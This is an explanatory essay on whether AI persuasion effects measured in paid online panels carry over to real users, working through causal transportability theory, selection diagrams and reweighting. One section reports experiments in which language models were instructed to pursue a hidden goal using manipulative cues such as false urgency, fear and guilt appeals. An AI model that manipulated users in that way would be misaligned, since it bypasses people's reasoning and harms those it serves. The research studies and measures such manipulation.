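# Carrying persuasion effects from online study panels to the people who use AI systems

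## What persuasion experiments measure and whom they measure it on

Research on AI persuasion studies how far contact with an AI system changes what people believe, favour or do. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject. Simon points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot and then check whether their views have changed. The participants come from study panels, pools of people who take part in online studies for money. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a paper on automating meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of many studies), tabulates AI persuasion experiments on vaccination, a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. The researchers recruited participants for all of these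 experiments through the online services Prolific, CloudResearch or Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The people who use a released AI system are a different population from the members of online study panels. Some of them are ill or in debt, some come back every day, and some have no wish to discuss politics with a machine. The term "deployment population" covers these people together with the topics and circumstances of their use. The external validity of panel experiments, meaning how far their results hold for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes, is in doubt.

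### A panel experiment from start to finish

The main purpose of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) was to compare AI with human persuaders such as champion debaters. Apart from the human persuaders, the study used the standard protocol.

The researchers recruited English-speaking adults through Prolific and paid them about £12 an hour. Each participant saw one of ten stances on British policy and rated it on three items from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a persuasive or control condition. In the persuasive condition, an AI instructed to rely on information argued for the stance. In the control condition, an AI chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. A chat could run for up to ten turns (a turn is a message and its reply), and participants could leave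 after the second. The median persuasive chat took six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same stance again.

The persuasion effect is the difference between the two conditions in the average final rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at 50, that the persuasive group finishes at 62 and the control group at 51. The effect is 11 points, not 12, because the control group shows that one point of the rise would have happened anyway, perhaps just from answering the question twice. (The real figure for AI in the first two of the team's four studies was about 14 points.)

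Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and the first rating makes the estimate of the AI's effect more precise. People who start at 10 and people who start at 90 will mostly finish far apart whatever the AI writes, and adjusting for the first rating removes much of this variation.

An effect size also depends on what the control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, gave its control group flip cards that argued for one side. Its effects are therefore measured against one-sided reading, and are probably smaller than they would be against a chat about nothing in particular. In the health experiments, the cards worked unusually well, which the researchers think may partly explain why the AI looked weak there.

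*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes agreement scales like this one as a common measure of attitude change. Participants state their opinions minutes after the chat, to the researchers paying them, and might move the slider just to be obliging. Hackenburg and colleagues have decent evidence against this explanation. When they surveyed participants again five to ten months later, a small part of the effect remained, and politeness should not last that long. This does not settle whether participants would act on their new opinions.

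### Averages and subgroups

Write $Y_1$ for the rating a person would give after the persuasive chat and $Y_0$ for the rating the same person would give after the neutral one. Nobody supplies both, which is why the experiment needs two groups. What it estimates is the average effect,

$$\tau = E[Y_1 - Y_0],$$

where $E$ means the average over everyone in the study. The effect within a subgroup $g$, say people over 60, is the same average over that subgroup alone:

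$$\tau_g = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid G = g].$$

The average effect across a study's participants is $\tau = \sum_g p_g \tau_g$, where $p_g$ is the share of participants in subgroup $g$ and $\tau_g$ is the average effect in that subgroup. It therefore depends on who is in the study as well as on how persuasive the AI is.

In a hypothetical panel of 1,000 people, 900 have plenty of company and 100 are isolated. Chatting with the AI slightly irritates the first group, who move one point away from its position, while the isolated participants move nine points towards it. The average shift across the panel is zero.

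| Group | Effect (points) | Share of panel | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has company | −1 | 90% | 50% |
| Isolated | +9 | 10% | 50% |
| **Average effect** | | **0** | **+4** |

The average effect in the panel is exactly zero, so a researcher who looked only at that average would report that the AI persuades nobody. In this example, half of the AI's users are isolated, so the average effect among users is four points, even though the AI has the same effect on each kind of person as it did in the panel.

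The researcher could look for the nine-point effect by analyzing the isolated participants separately, provided the study had asked participants whether they were isolated. If ratings within each condition have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the effect in the whole sample (500 people per condition) is $20\sqrt{2/500}$, or about 1.3 points. For the isolated group, with 50 people per condition, it is 4 points, so a nine-point effect only just stands out from chance. If isolated people had made up 1% of the panel, there would be five per condition and the standard error would be nearly 13 points.

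Isolation is an effect modifier here, meaning that the size of the effect depends on it. Real experiments have effect modifiers too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of protocol with 76,977 British participants and found an average effect of 9.4 points, but 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the stance. Part of that gap may come from the rating scale, since a person who already rates a stance at 85 has little room to move up.

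### Persuasion and manipulation

Most researchers use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up to the listener's scrutiny. Simon differs only in terminology, using "persuasion" for rational persuasion alone and treating manipulation as its opposite.

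The distinction concerns how an influence works, and the difference between two average ratings carries no information about that. Take two chats that each move people ten points on a pension reform. In one the AI sets out accurate costs; in the other it invents a deadline and hints that only a selfish person would object. The effect size is identical. It can also be zero when manipulation has taken place, because an attempt may fail. Akbulut and colleagues count a failed attempt as a harm in its own right, which they call process harm, and distinguish it from outcome harm, where the influence succeeds and leaves the person worse off. (Legal definitions often require harm to result.)

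In their data, more manipulative cues did not consistently go with more belief change. In one condition the researchers told the model to use specific cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In another they gave it the same hidden goal without asking for the cues, and told it not to deceive. In the public policy chats, a second language model acting as judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under the first instruction and in 8.8% under the second, but the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or agreed to act. Compared with the hidden goal alone, explicit instruction made participants in finance more likely to strengthen a belief they already leaned towards, and participants in health more likely to switch sides. Chats with appeals to fear or guilt tended to go with less belief change, while chats that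 maligned some group of people tended to go with more. Those are correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, and I would not rely much on any single one.

Researchers also cannot simply ask participants whether the AI misled them. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccuracy is not the same as manipulation, but people who cannot detect inaccurate claims are unlikely to report manipulation reliably.

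### An old worry and four differences

Doubts about whether persuasion results from the laboratory apply outside it are much older than chatbots. Around 1940, with fascism abroad and radio in most homes, American social scientists began to study propaganda, expecting the public to be easily led. According to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, they found that the public seemed nearly immune. Experiments, meanwhile, kept producing large changes in attitude.

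In a 1959 paper, the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments find larger persuasion effects than surveys do. Experimenters expose everyone to the message and measure the change, while survey researchers ask people what they have come across in ordinary life and what they now think. Hovland argued that both sets of results could be right because the two methods observe different situations. Outside the laboratory, people largely choose what they attend to, tend to choose what they already agree with, and talk it over with friends and family. Experimenters also tend to pick issues on which opinion can move, while surveys deal with deeply held convictions. Hovland also saw a weakness in surveys that rely on people's memory of what they have seen or heard. People remember this poorly, so these surveys can miss real effects.

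Four years later, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley gave the general problem of external validity its standard form, asking to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises (quoted in Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014, *External Validity*). For conversational AI, four differences between study panels and deployment matter most.

Panel members have signed up for studies and agreed to take part in the particular experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI kept its lead over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, which suggests that the lead holds across most of the panel. They add that people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently. Testing more subgroups of people who did opt in cannot rule that out.

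Experiments also differ from deployed use in their topics and outcomes. For the first ten issues in their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues chose stances with moderate public support, so that ratings could move in both directions. This is good experimental practice, but it also selects for movable issues, as Hovland described. Stakes are low because researchers are not allowed to do participants real harm. The largest sacrifice in the 2026 experiments was a £1 bonus that participants could give to charity. People also talk to deployed systems about mental health and romance, which Akbulut and colleagues list among the contexts still to be studied.

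Panel studies also use forced exposure, which means participants must attend to a message they could skip in ordinary life. This requirement was mild in the 2025 experiments, where people could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so many of them evidently did not mind. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that people would keep up demanding political discussions outside a survey, and Simon regards getting someone's attention as the hard part of persuasion. If a chat moves people ten points but only one in fifty of those invited takes part, the average shift across everyone invited is 0.2 points.

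Finally, the typical panel participant talks to the AI about an issue once, for 15 minutes, whereas a user may return daily for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. Repetition might sustain the persuasive effect or compound it.

Users are free to ignore the AI, which should make its effects smaller in real use than in panels, but vulnerability and long contact could make them larger, at least for some people. A panel result therefore does not set an upper or lower limit on the effects after release.

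A developer who says that a system does not manipulate its users is making a claim about the deployment population, but the evidence usually comes from a panel. Google, for example, used the method of Akbulut and colleagues for the manipulation results it published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. Akbulut and colleagues found that their results varied by topic and country, so they advise testing a system in the places and on the subjects where people will use it. Even then, a finding of no average effect is compatible with a large effect on a small group, as in the invented panel above, and the developer still has to make assumptions about how the panel differs from the users. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers seldom state the assumptions that would justify carrying a result over, because doing so invites criticism, and prefer to list threats to external validity, which sounds prudent.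 They propose writing those assumptions down in causal graphs called selection diagrams, where others can challenge them.

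## When causal theory allows an effect to be carried to another population

A warning that panel members rely on chatbots less than users do leaves readers guessing how much the difference matters. Pearl and Bareinboim want to replace such warnings with "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a result carries over, and then do the calculation those conditions permit. Plain English is enough to describe a threat to validity, but stating which mechanisms two populations share and which differ requires a notation that represents each mechanism separately.

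### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a drawing of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly influence the second. Let $X$ be whether a person has a political conversation with a chatbot, $Y$ the person's opinion afterwards, and $Z$ whether the person relies heavily on chatbots in daily life. Heavy reliance may make people likelier to have such a conversation and also easier to move, so the graph has the arrows $Z \to X$, $Z \to Y$ and $X \to Y$. Behind each variable stands a function that fixes its value from the variables with arrows into it, plus background factors $u$ that the graph leaves out:

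$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \qquad x = f_X(z, u_X), \qquad y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y).$$

We don't need to know these functions, because the graph records only their inputs. Each missing arrow is an assumption. Leaving out the arrow from $X$ to $Z$ means assuming that the conversation does not change how much the person relies on chatbots, which is reasonable for one 15-minute chat but much less so for a year of them. If a hidden factor such as interest in politics affects both $X$ and $Y$, they are conventionally joined with a dashed two-headed arc.

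The ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ describes the opinions of people who happened to have the conversation. They may hold those opinions for the same reasons that led them to the chatbot. $P(y \mid do(x))$ describes the opinions people would hold if someone gave everybody the conversation. The do-operator replaces the function $f_X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves everything else alone, which removes every arrow into $X$ on the graph. Random assignment does the same thing in practice, so a panel experiment estimates $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the panel. The average effect $\tau$ is the mean of $Y$ under $do(X=1)$ minus its mean under $do(X=0)$.

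One more tool, d-separation, makes it possible to read from the graph which variables are independent of each other. A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables blocks a path in either of two situations:

- The set contains a variable on the path that sends out an arrow along it.
- The path contains a collider, meaning a variable where two arrowheads meet, and the set contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it.

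If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, those two are independent once the values in the set are known. Conditioning on a collider, which is a common consequence of two variables, can link them even if they were independent before. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin tosses and a report that at least one coin landed tails. The report depends on both tosses, and once it is known, seeing heads on one coin means the other landed tails.

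### Selection nodes and the definition of transportability

Now take two populations, the panel and the deployment population, and mark everything that belongs to the deployment population with a star. A selection diagram is the causal graph that the two share, with extra square nodes labelled $S$. An arrow runs from a selection node to a variable wherever the function behind that variable, or the distribution of its background factors, might differ between the populations. Leaving such an arrow out is therefore the bold move, because it amounts to claiming that the mechanism is the same in both. Selection nodes are not ordinary random variables, as Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variable selection for transportability*. They work like a switch, and setting $S$ to the value $s^*$ turns a statement about the panel into one about users:

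$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), s^*).$$

If a researcher has no reason to think the populations share any mechanism, they have to point a selection node at every variable, and then nothing from the panel carries over.

The standard version of the problem uses three bodies of data: observations of the panel ($P$), the results of experiments on the panel ($I$), and observations of the users ($P^*$), on whom no experiments are run. Pearl and Bareinboim call the effect $P^*(y \mid do(x))$ transportable if it is uniquely computable from $P$, $I$ and $P^*$ in any model that fits the selection diagram. An effect is not transportable if two models fit the diagram and give the same $P$, $I$ and $P^*$ but different effects among users. Larger samples cannot show which of the two models is correct.

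### The basic transport formula

Suppose the populations differ only in how common heavy reliance is, so that the diagram has one selection node, with the arrow $S \to Z$. The formula then takes four steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= P(y \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).
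\end{aligned}
$$

The first line sets $S$ to $s^*$ to represent the users. The second splits people by their level of reliance, which is always allowed. The third drops $s^*$ from the first factor, which requires the causal assumption. With the arrows into $X$ removed, the only path from $S$ to $Y$ runs through $Z$, and conditioning on $Z$ blocks it. So heavy reliers on the panel respond to the conversation as heavy reliers among the users would. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables s-admissible if, together with $X$, it separates $S$ from $Y$ in the graph without arrows into $X$. The last line follows because there is no arrow from $X$ to $Z$. The conversation does not affect reliance, so the share of heavy reliers is the same with or without the intervention.

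The first factor in the result comes from the panel experiment, and the second comes from a count of users. Subtracting the mean outcome in the control condition from the mean in the persuasive condition gives a formula of the same form for effects, $\tau^* = \sum_z \tau_z P^*(z)$.

In an example with invented numbers, the conversation moves heavy reliers by 12 points and everyone else by 4. Heavy reliers make up 10% of the panel and 40% of users.

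| | Heavy reliers | Everyone else | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 | 0.90 × 4 = 3.6 | **4.8 points** |
| Users | 0.40 × 12 = 4.8 | 0.60 × 4 = 2.4 | **7.2 points** |

The arithmetic is the same as for the isolated panel members in the previous section. *Generalizing Experimental Findings* (Pearl, 2015) reports that eighteenth-century demographers used it to predict overall mortality from death rates at each age. The graph adds a test of when the arithmetic is right.

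Suppose the researchers never asked about reliance but do know who pays for a chatbot subscription. Among heavy reliers, 90% subscribe, compared with 10% of everyone else, but subscribing does not itself make anyone easier to persuade. On the panel, 18% of people subscribe. Half of them are heavy reliers, so the effect is 8 points among subscribers and 4.1 among non-subscribers. Among users, 42% subscribe, so reweighting the panel by subscription gives 0.42 × 8 + 0.58 × 4.1, or 5.7 points.

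This answer is wrong whichever way the 42% came about. If 40% of users are heavy reliers and people subscribe for the same reasons as on the panel, the true effect is 7.2 points. If users are no more reliant than panel members and a cheap offer brought in extra subscribers, the true effect is 4.8 points, and the researchers should not have adjusted the panel result. The subscription rates are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them which is true. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with a comparison of Los Angeles and New York that uses language skills as a proxy for age. They conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

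### How the answer depends on where the populations differ

The formula depends on where the selection node is, and for one position there may be no formula. In the table, $M$ is engagement with the conversation, which comes after $X$ and before $Y$.

| Selection node points at | Effect among users | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| $X$, having the conversation | Same as in the panel | No other selection node |
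| $Z$, a trait people bring to the conversation | $\sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$ | $Z$ measured in both populations |
| $M$, engagement | $\sum_m P(y \mid do(x), m)\,P^*(m \mid x)$ | No hidden common cause of $X$ and $M$, or of $M$ and $Y$ |
| $Y$, the opinion itself | No formula | (Holds when $X$ and $Y$ share hidden causes) |

Users may start political conversations far less often than panel members, whom researchers pay to have them. If this is the only difference between the two groups, the panel effect carries over unchanged. The experiment already removed every arrow into $X$, including the one from $S$, so what normally leads people into the conversation doesn't change its effect on them.

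The effect that carries over is the average across all users if every one of them had the conversation. It can differ from the average among users who choose to have it, which will be nearer 12 points than 4.8 if most of them are heavy reliers. The total shift in opinion also depends on how many people choose to have the conversation.

**A difference in engagement.** Now suppose that users are as persuadable as panel members but get bored sooner. Let $M$ be whether the conversation is long or short. The derivation starts as before, by splitting people according to $M$ and dropping $s^*$ from the first factor, and this leaves

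$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(y \mid do(x), m)\, P^*(m \mid do(x)).$$

The second factor, $P^*(m \mid do(x))$, is the engagement users would show if someone gave all of them the conversation. Nobody has run that experiment. But if no hidden variable influences both whether users have the conversation and how they engage with it, this factor equals $P^*(m \mid x)$, the engagement of users who chose to have such conversations, which a developer can measure from its logs.

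Suppose that persuasive conversations shift people's views by 12 points when long and 4 points when short, and that neutral conversations have no effect. On the panel, 80% of persuasive conversations are long, so the average effect is 10.4 points. If only 25% are long among users, the average effect there is 6 points.

This calculation also assumes that engagement and opinion share no hidden cause, which is implausible. People who care about pension reform probably talk about it for longer, and they may also be easier or harder to persuade. Engagement is then a collider between the selection node and interest in the topic, and looking only at long conversations creates an association between the two. A panel member may stay for ten turns for the fee, while a user who stays that long is probably interested. The long conversations in the two populations therefore involve different kinds of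 people, and the 12 points need not apply to both.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that when hidden factors connect $M$ with $Y$ and also $X$ with $Y$, no transport formula exists, even with unlimited experiments on the panel. This matters for the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which participants could leave after the second turn, so they chose how long to talk. To use chat length for transport, a researcher would have to measure whatever makes people both talk longer and respond differently.

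The other condition, on $X$ and $M$, is easier to get around. Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second randomised experiment, in the target population, can estimate $P^*(m \mid do(x))$ directly. A developer could open a conversation on some topic with a random sample of users and record how long they stay, without asking for their opinions.

The selection node points at $Y$ when the same conversation might affect users and panel members differently, for reasons that no measured variable captures. If nothing hidden influences both having the conversation and the opinion afterwards, the effect among users is $P^*(y \mid x)$, which researchers can observe directly without the panel. If there are hidden causes of both, as is normal for political talk, there is no formula for carrying the panel's effect over to users.

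To see why, suppose that half of all people are open and half are wary, that researchers cannot tell which is which, and that among users only the open ones discuss politics with a chatbot. User records then include no political conversations with wary people. The panel experiment does include them, but the arrow from $S$ to $Y$ means that wary users may not respond as wary panel members do. The conversation could persuade wary users or have no effect on them, and the panel results and user records would be the same in either case. The formal proof by Bareinboim and Pearl uses two small models with binary variables. The models produce the same observable data, but if everyone in the target population received the treatment, the outcome would occur in half the people under one model and in all of them under the other.

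Taking part in a study is one reason to suspect an arrow into $Y$. In *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*, Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) discuss Hawthorne effects, which are changes in behaviour caused by being observed. They cite an experiment in which researchers randomly decided who would give informed consent, then gave everyone a placebo. Those who had not gone through the consent procedure reported better sleep. Panel members who know a researcher will ask for their opinion again in 15 minutes may well listen differently from someone at home.

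Measuring another variable sometimes removes the problem. If users respond more strongly only because more of them rely heavily on AI, the diagram has an arrow into $Y$ as long as reliance is unmeasured. Once researchers measure reliance, they can redraw the arrow to point at $Z$, and the basic formula applies.

### What the algorithm returns

The derivations above used three kinds of move: dropping $s^*$ where $S$ made no difference to the outcome, replacing $do(x)$ with plain $x$ where nothing hidden confounded the two, and dropping $do(x)$ where the intervention had no effect. These are instances of the three rules of the do-calculus, which Judea Pearl published in 1995. With $G_{\overline{X}}$ for the graph without arrows into $X$, and $w$ for anything else held fixed, the rule behind the first move reads

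$$P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad \text{if } Y \text{ and } Z \text{ are independent given } X, W \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}}.$$

The other two rules have the same form, with different arrows deleted from the graph. An effect is transportable if the rules can turn $P(y \mid do(x), s^*)$ into an expression in which $s^*$ and the do-operator never appear in the same term. Terms with a do-operator then come from experiments on the panel, and terms with $s^*$ come from observing users.

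For a large graph, it is not obvious which rules to apply in what order, or whether any sequence will work. Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm, sID, determines both. It discards variables that cannot influence the outcome and divides the rest into clusters whose members are linked by hidden common causes. For each cluster, it checks whether that part of the effect carries over directly from the experiment and, if not, whether it can be computed from observations of the target population. If every part can be obtained in one of these ways, the algorithm multiplies and sums the parts to produce a transport formula.

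If some part passes neither check, the algorithm stops and returns the piece of the graph that caused the failure. This piece always contains an s-hedge, which is a pair of nested clusters of variables bound together by hidden causes. A selection node points into the clusters, and only the larger one includes the treatment. The smallest example is the diagram with $S \to Y$ and hidden causes of $X$ and $Y$, where the inner cluster is $Y$ alone and the outer cluster is $X$ and $Y$ together.

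Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the algorithm is complete, so if it fails to find a formula for carrying an effect over, none exists. This result takes the diagram as given and deliberately assumes the worst about it, allowing any variable to modify the effect in any way. Under stronger assumptions, such as that two influences simply add up, researchers can sometimes carry over effects that the algorithm rejects.

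Since the algorithm requires only the diagram, researchers can run it before they collect any data. The formula it returns shows which variables to measure and in which population. If the formula contains $P^*(z)$ for reliance, the panel survey needs a question about reliance, and the developer needs the same information about its users. The survey can omit variables that do not appear in the formula.

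There are many panel experiments on AI persuasion, and the theory also covers combining them. Bareinboim and Pearl report that several source populations together may yield a formula where no single one does, because each can supply a part that the others lack. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) restates the matching criterion for failure, a version of the s-hedge for many sources. Ordinary meta-analysis is much cruder. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes its weighted averages as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Pooling twenty studies of Prolific members narrows the margin of error around the effect on Prolific members, but it doesn't bring the estimate closer to the effect on AI users if the two groups differ in something that modifies the effect.

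### The same result without graphs

Many statisticians and epidemiologists reach the basic formula through potential outcomes, the ratings $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ that a person would give with and without the persuasive conversation. The central assumption, conditional exchangeability, is that people with the same measured characteristics would respond alike on average in both populations:

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid Z = z, \text{panel}] = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid Z = z, \text{users}].$$

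Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart relied on a condition of this kind in a 2010 paper on generalising from a clinical trial. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, call it "a strong and untestable assumption" and set out what else the method needs. Within the study, researchers must assign people to conditions at random, with some chance of each condition for every kind of person. The treatment must be the same in both populations, and taking part in the study must not affect the outcome in any other way. Finally there must be overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target population also appears in the study. Overlap need only hold in that direction, so a panel may include kinds of people who never use the system. (If a kind of user is missing from the panel, the formula has an empty slot where that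 group's effect should be.)

The requirement that the treatment be the same also rules out people influencing one another. Panel members are strangers who chat alone, whereas users may discuss the answer with friends who asked the same chatbot. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) extends selection diagrams to cover this influence. Its diagrams have one selection node for differences in people's characteristics and another for differences in the structure of their network.

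When $Z$ is a single yes-or-no trait, the formula is a two-line sum. With a dozen traits there are too many combinations to tabulate, and researchers usually weight the participants. They pool the panel with a sample of users, estimate each person's probability $p(z)$ of belonging to the panel given their traits, and give each panel member the weight

$$w(z) = \frac{1 - p(z)}{p(z)},$$

which is the odds of belonging to the target population. Take 1,000 panel members and 1,000 users from the reliance example. The pool contains 100 heavy reliers from the panel and 400 from the users, so each panel member who relies heavily gets a weight of 4. Everyone else on the panel gets 600/900, or two-thirds. The weighted panel then has 400 heavy reliers and 600 others, just like the users, and its average effect is 7.2 points.

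Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Here a tenth of the panel carries two-fifths of the total weight, and by the usual approximation the 1,000 participants give only about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones. An alternative is to fit a model on the panel that predicts the outcome from treatment and traits, apply it to the users and average the predictions. Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches and give the right answer in large samples if either the weighting model or the outcome model is correct.

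Dahabreh and colleagues compared all of these methods in simulations. With 200 trial participants from a cohort of 2,000, and with participation strongly dependent on the effect modifier, the unadjusted trial result overstated the effect on non-participants by 0.77, where the average effect in the whole cohort was 1. The average estimate from each adjusted method was within 0.06 of the true effect. But the weighting estimators had variances of 1.1 to 4.5, compared with less than 0.1 for the outcome model and 0.15 to 0.26 for the doubly robust methods. The researchers gave every method a correct model, which is not guaranteed with real data.

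They also applied the methods to a 1970s trial of heart surgery, in which 780 of 2,099 eligible patients agreed to randomisation. Among trial participants, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by an estimated 3.0 percentage points. The transported estimates for patients who had declined randomisation were between 1.3 and 1.9 points, and all the confidence intervals included zero. The two groups had similar measured characteristics, so there was little to correct.

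Carrying results to an entirely different population is messier. In *Transporting*, Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) tried to carry the results of a chemotherapy trial, which enrolled 3,871 women between 2002 and 2010, to 46,739 women in a cancer registry who were diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. The trial lacked data on HER2, a protein that matters for treatment, for 53% of its patients, compared with 10% in the registry, so the researchers had to merge "negative" and "unknown" into one category. Even after weighting, the trial patients differed from the registry patients on some characteristics. A developer would face the same difficulty with persuasion, because researchers can ask panel members how lonely they are, but usage logs don't record this.

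### Choosing what to adjust for

The graphical and potential-outcomes versions agree when all the adjustment variables are traits people had before the study. They differ on variables that the treatment affects, such as engagement, which potential-outcomes researchers generally avoid conditioning on. Pearl shows in the 2015 paper that the usual exchangeability condition seldom holds for these variables, even where the graph yields a valid formula like the one for $M$ above. Pearl also doubts that anyone can judge these conditions without drawing the graph, since they may involve several separation tests on different versions of it.

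An arrow from $Z$ to $Y$ in a causal graph means that the trait influences the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the trait changes the size of the treatment effect. Suppose older people are ten points more favourable to a pension reform than younger people, before and after the chat, and that the chat moves everyone by five points. Age then helps predict users' opinions but not the persuasion effect. Mehrotra and colleagues give a similar example, a hypothetical trial of a programme to prevent cognitive decline. Blood pressure and a gene both affect the risk of decline, and both differ between the populations, so the selection diagram calls for adjusting for both. But the difference in risk between the two arms depends only on blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure is enough to transport that difference, though not the ratio of the risks or the risk in either arm.

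In simulations by the same team, adding variables that differed between the populations but did not affect the outcome made the estimates noisier, while adding causes of the outcome made them more precise. The team advises looking for causes of the outcome first and worrying less about visible differences between the populations. For AI persuasion, this would favour asking about prior opinion, knowledge of the topic and trust in chatbots over the standard reweighting by age, sex and region, unless these demographic characteristics also affect opinions. Researchers have to compare results across samples to establish which characteristics do modify persuasion.

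### The objection that nobody knows the graph

This method depends on a diagram that the researcher has to draw. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that drawing it takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal graph, because the researcher must also know which mechanisms the two populations share. A researcher who forgets a selection node will still get a formula, an estimate and a confidence interval, but all three will be wrong and nothing in them will show the mistake.

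They answer that researchers need such knowledge with or without the diagrams, because any causal conclusion from observational data depends on judgements about factors that nobody measured. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers to do without the theory. Quoting a panel effect as the effect on users amounts to accepting a diagram in which no selection node points at anything that matters, and most researchers would find that claim too strong if they saw it drawn.

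It is a weaker reply to someone who wants a number for users. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that causal discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data, might help where background knowledge is insufficient. These algorithms can usually narrow the graph down only to a Markov equivalence class, a group of graphs that imply the same independences. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) addresses transportability and Markov equivalence together, so the problem is under active study. But the two explanations for the subscription rate fitted the same data and gave 4.8 and 7.2 points, and no discovery algorithm could choose between them from those data alone. Caution does not solve the problem either. Because leaving out an arrow is always the stronger assumption, a careful researcher will add selection nodes wherever there is doubt, but with enough of them the algorithm reports that no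 formula exists.

A researcher can still draw several diagrams that experts find plausible and compute the effect under each. If the answers are close, the disagreement about the graph does not matter much. If they are far apart, the comparison shows which fact the researcher needs to find out, such as how many users rely heavily on chatbots in the subscription example. Dahabreh and colleagues add that researchers can check the assumptions against data on treatment and outcomes from the target population, where they exist. For a deployed chatbot, that means measuring the opinions of at least some real users. Where no defensible diagram yields a formula, the data may still limit the effect to a range, which *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines as partial transportability.

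## What can be concluded when the theory's conditions fail

A selection diagram for AI persuasion needs at least seven variables. The treatment is whether a person has a persuasive or a neutral conversation with the AI system, and the outcome is the person's belief afterwards. Engagement, meaning how long and how attentively the person talks, comes between them. The other four variables precede the conversation: the person's mental state, their trust in AI systems, the topic, and their prior belief about it.

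The system influences belief directly through what it writes and indirectly through engagement. Mental state, trust, topic and prior belief each influence both engagement and later belief. Mental state also influences trust and topic (someone worried about money may ask about debt), and topic influences prior belief, because people hold firmer initial views on some subjects than on others. Random assignment removes any arrows from these four variables into the treatment.

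The differences between panels and deployment belong at different places on this graph, and reweighting repairs only some of them.

| Difference | Selection node points at | Can reweighting repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members sign up for studies | Mental state, trust, prior belief | Yes, if researchers measure these traits in both groups and the panel contains every kind of user |
| Researchers choose the topic and keep the stakes low | Topic, belief afterwards | Yes for topics that the experiments cover, no for the stakes |
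| Participants must attend | The system, engagement | Only with data on users' engagement and on everything that affects both engagement and belief |
| One short chat replaces months of use | No node fits, because the treatment differs | No |

To correct for the repairable differences, a developer may be able to get the topic and length of every conversation from its logs, but it would have to survey a sample of users about trust and mental state. The correction for engagement also requires that mental state, trust, topic and prior belief be the only common causes of engagement and belief, as the diagram assumes.

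A difference in stakes may change how a person arrives at an answer. Someone who changes their rating of pension reform in a study may be much more careful when deciding whether to move their own pension, and no measured trait of the person accounts for that difference.

The graph cannot represent months of use. The treatment in a panel experiment has only two values, a persuasive chat and a neutral one, and months of conversations are neither. A selection node cannot add a new value, because it only marks a difference in how a variable gets its value. Months of use also need a different graph, with a separate copy of each variable for every conversation, because each conversation can affect the user's trust in later ones.

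### People who never enter the panel

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults, so their panels had no minors, and people in the middle of a mental health crisis are unlikely to take paid surveys. If minors or people in crisis use the system, overlap fails. Weighting cannot fix this because the panel has nobody like them to give extra weight to.

The failure is easier to miss in an outcome model, which will produce predictions even for people unlike anyone in the study. In simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues, models extrapolated beyond the study data without bias, but the researchers had given them the correct equation. Nobody knows the correct equation for how a 14-year-old responds to a chatbot, and it can't be learned from a panel of adults.

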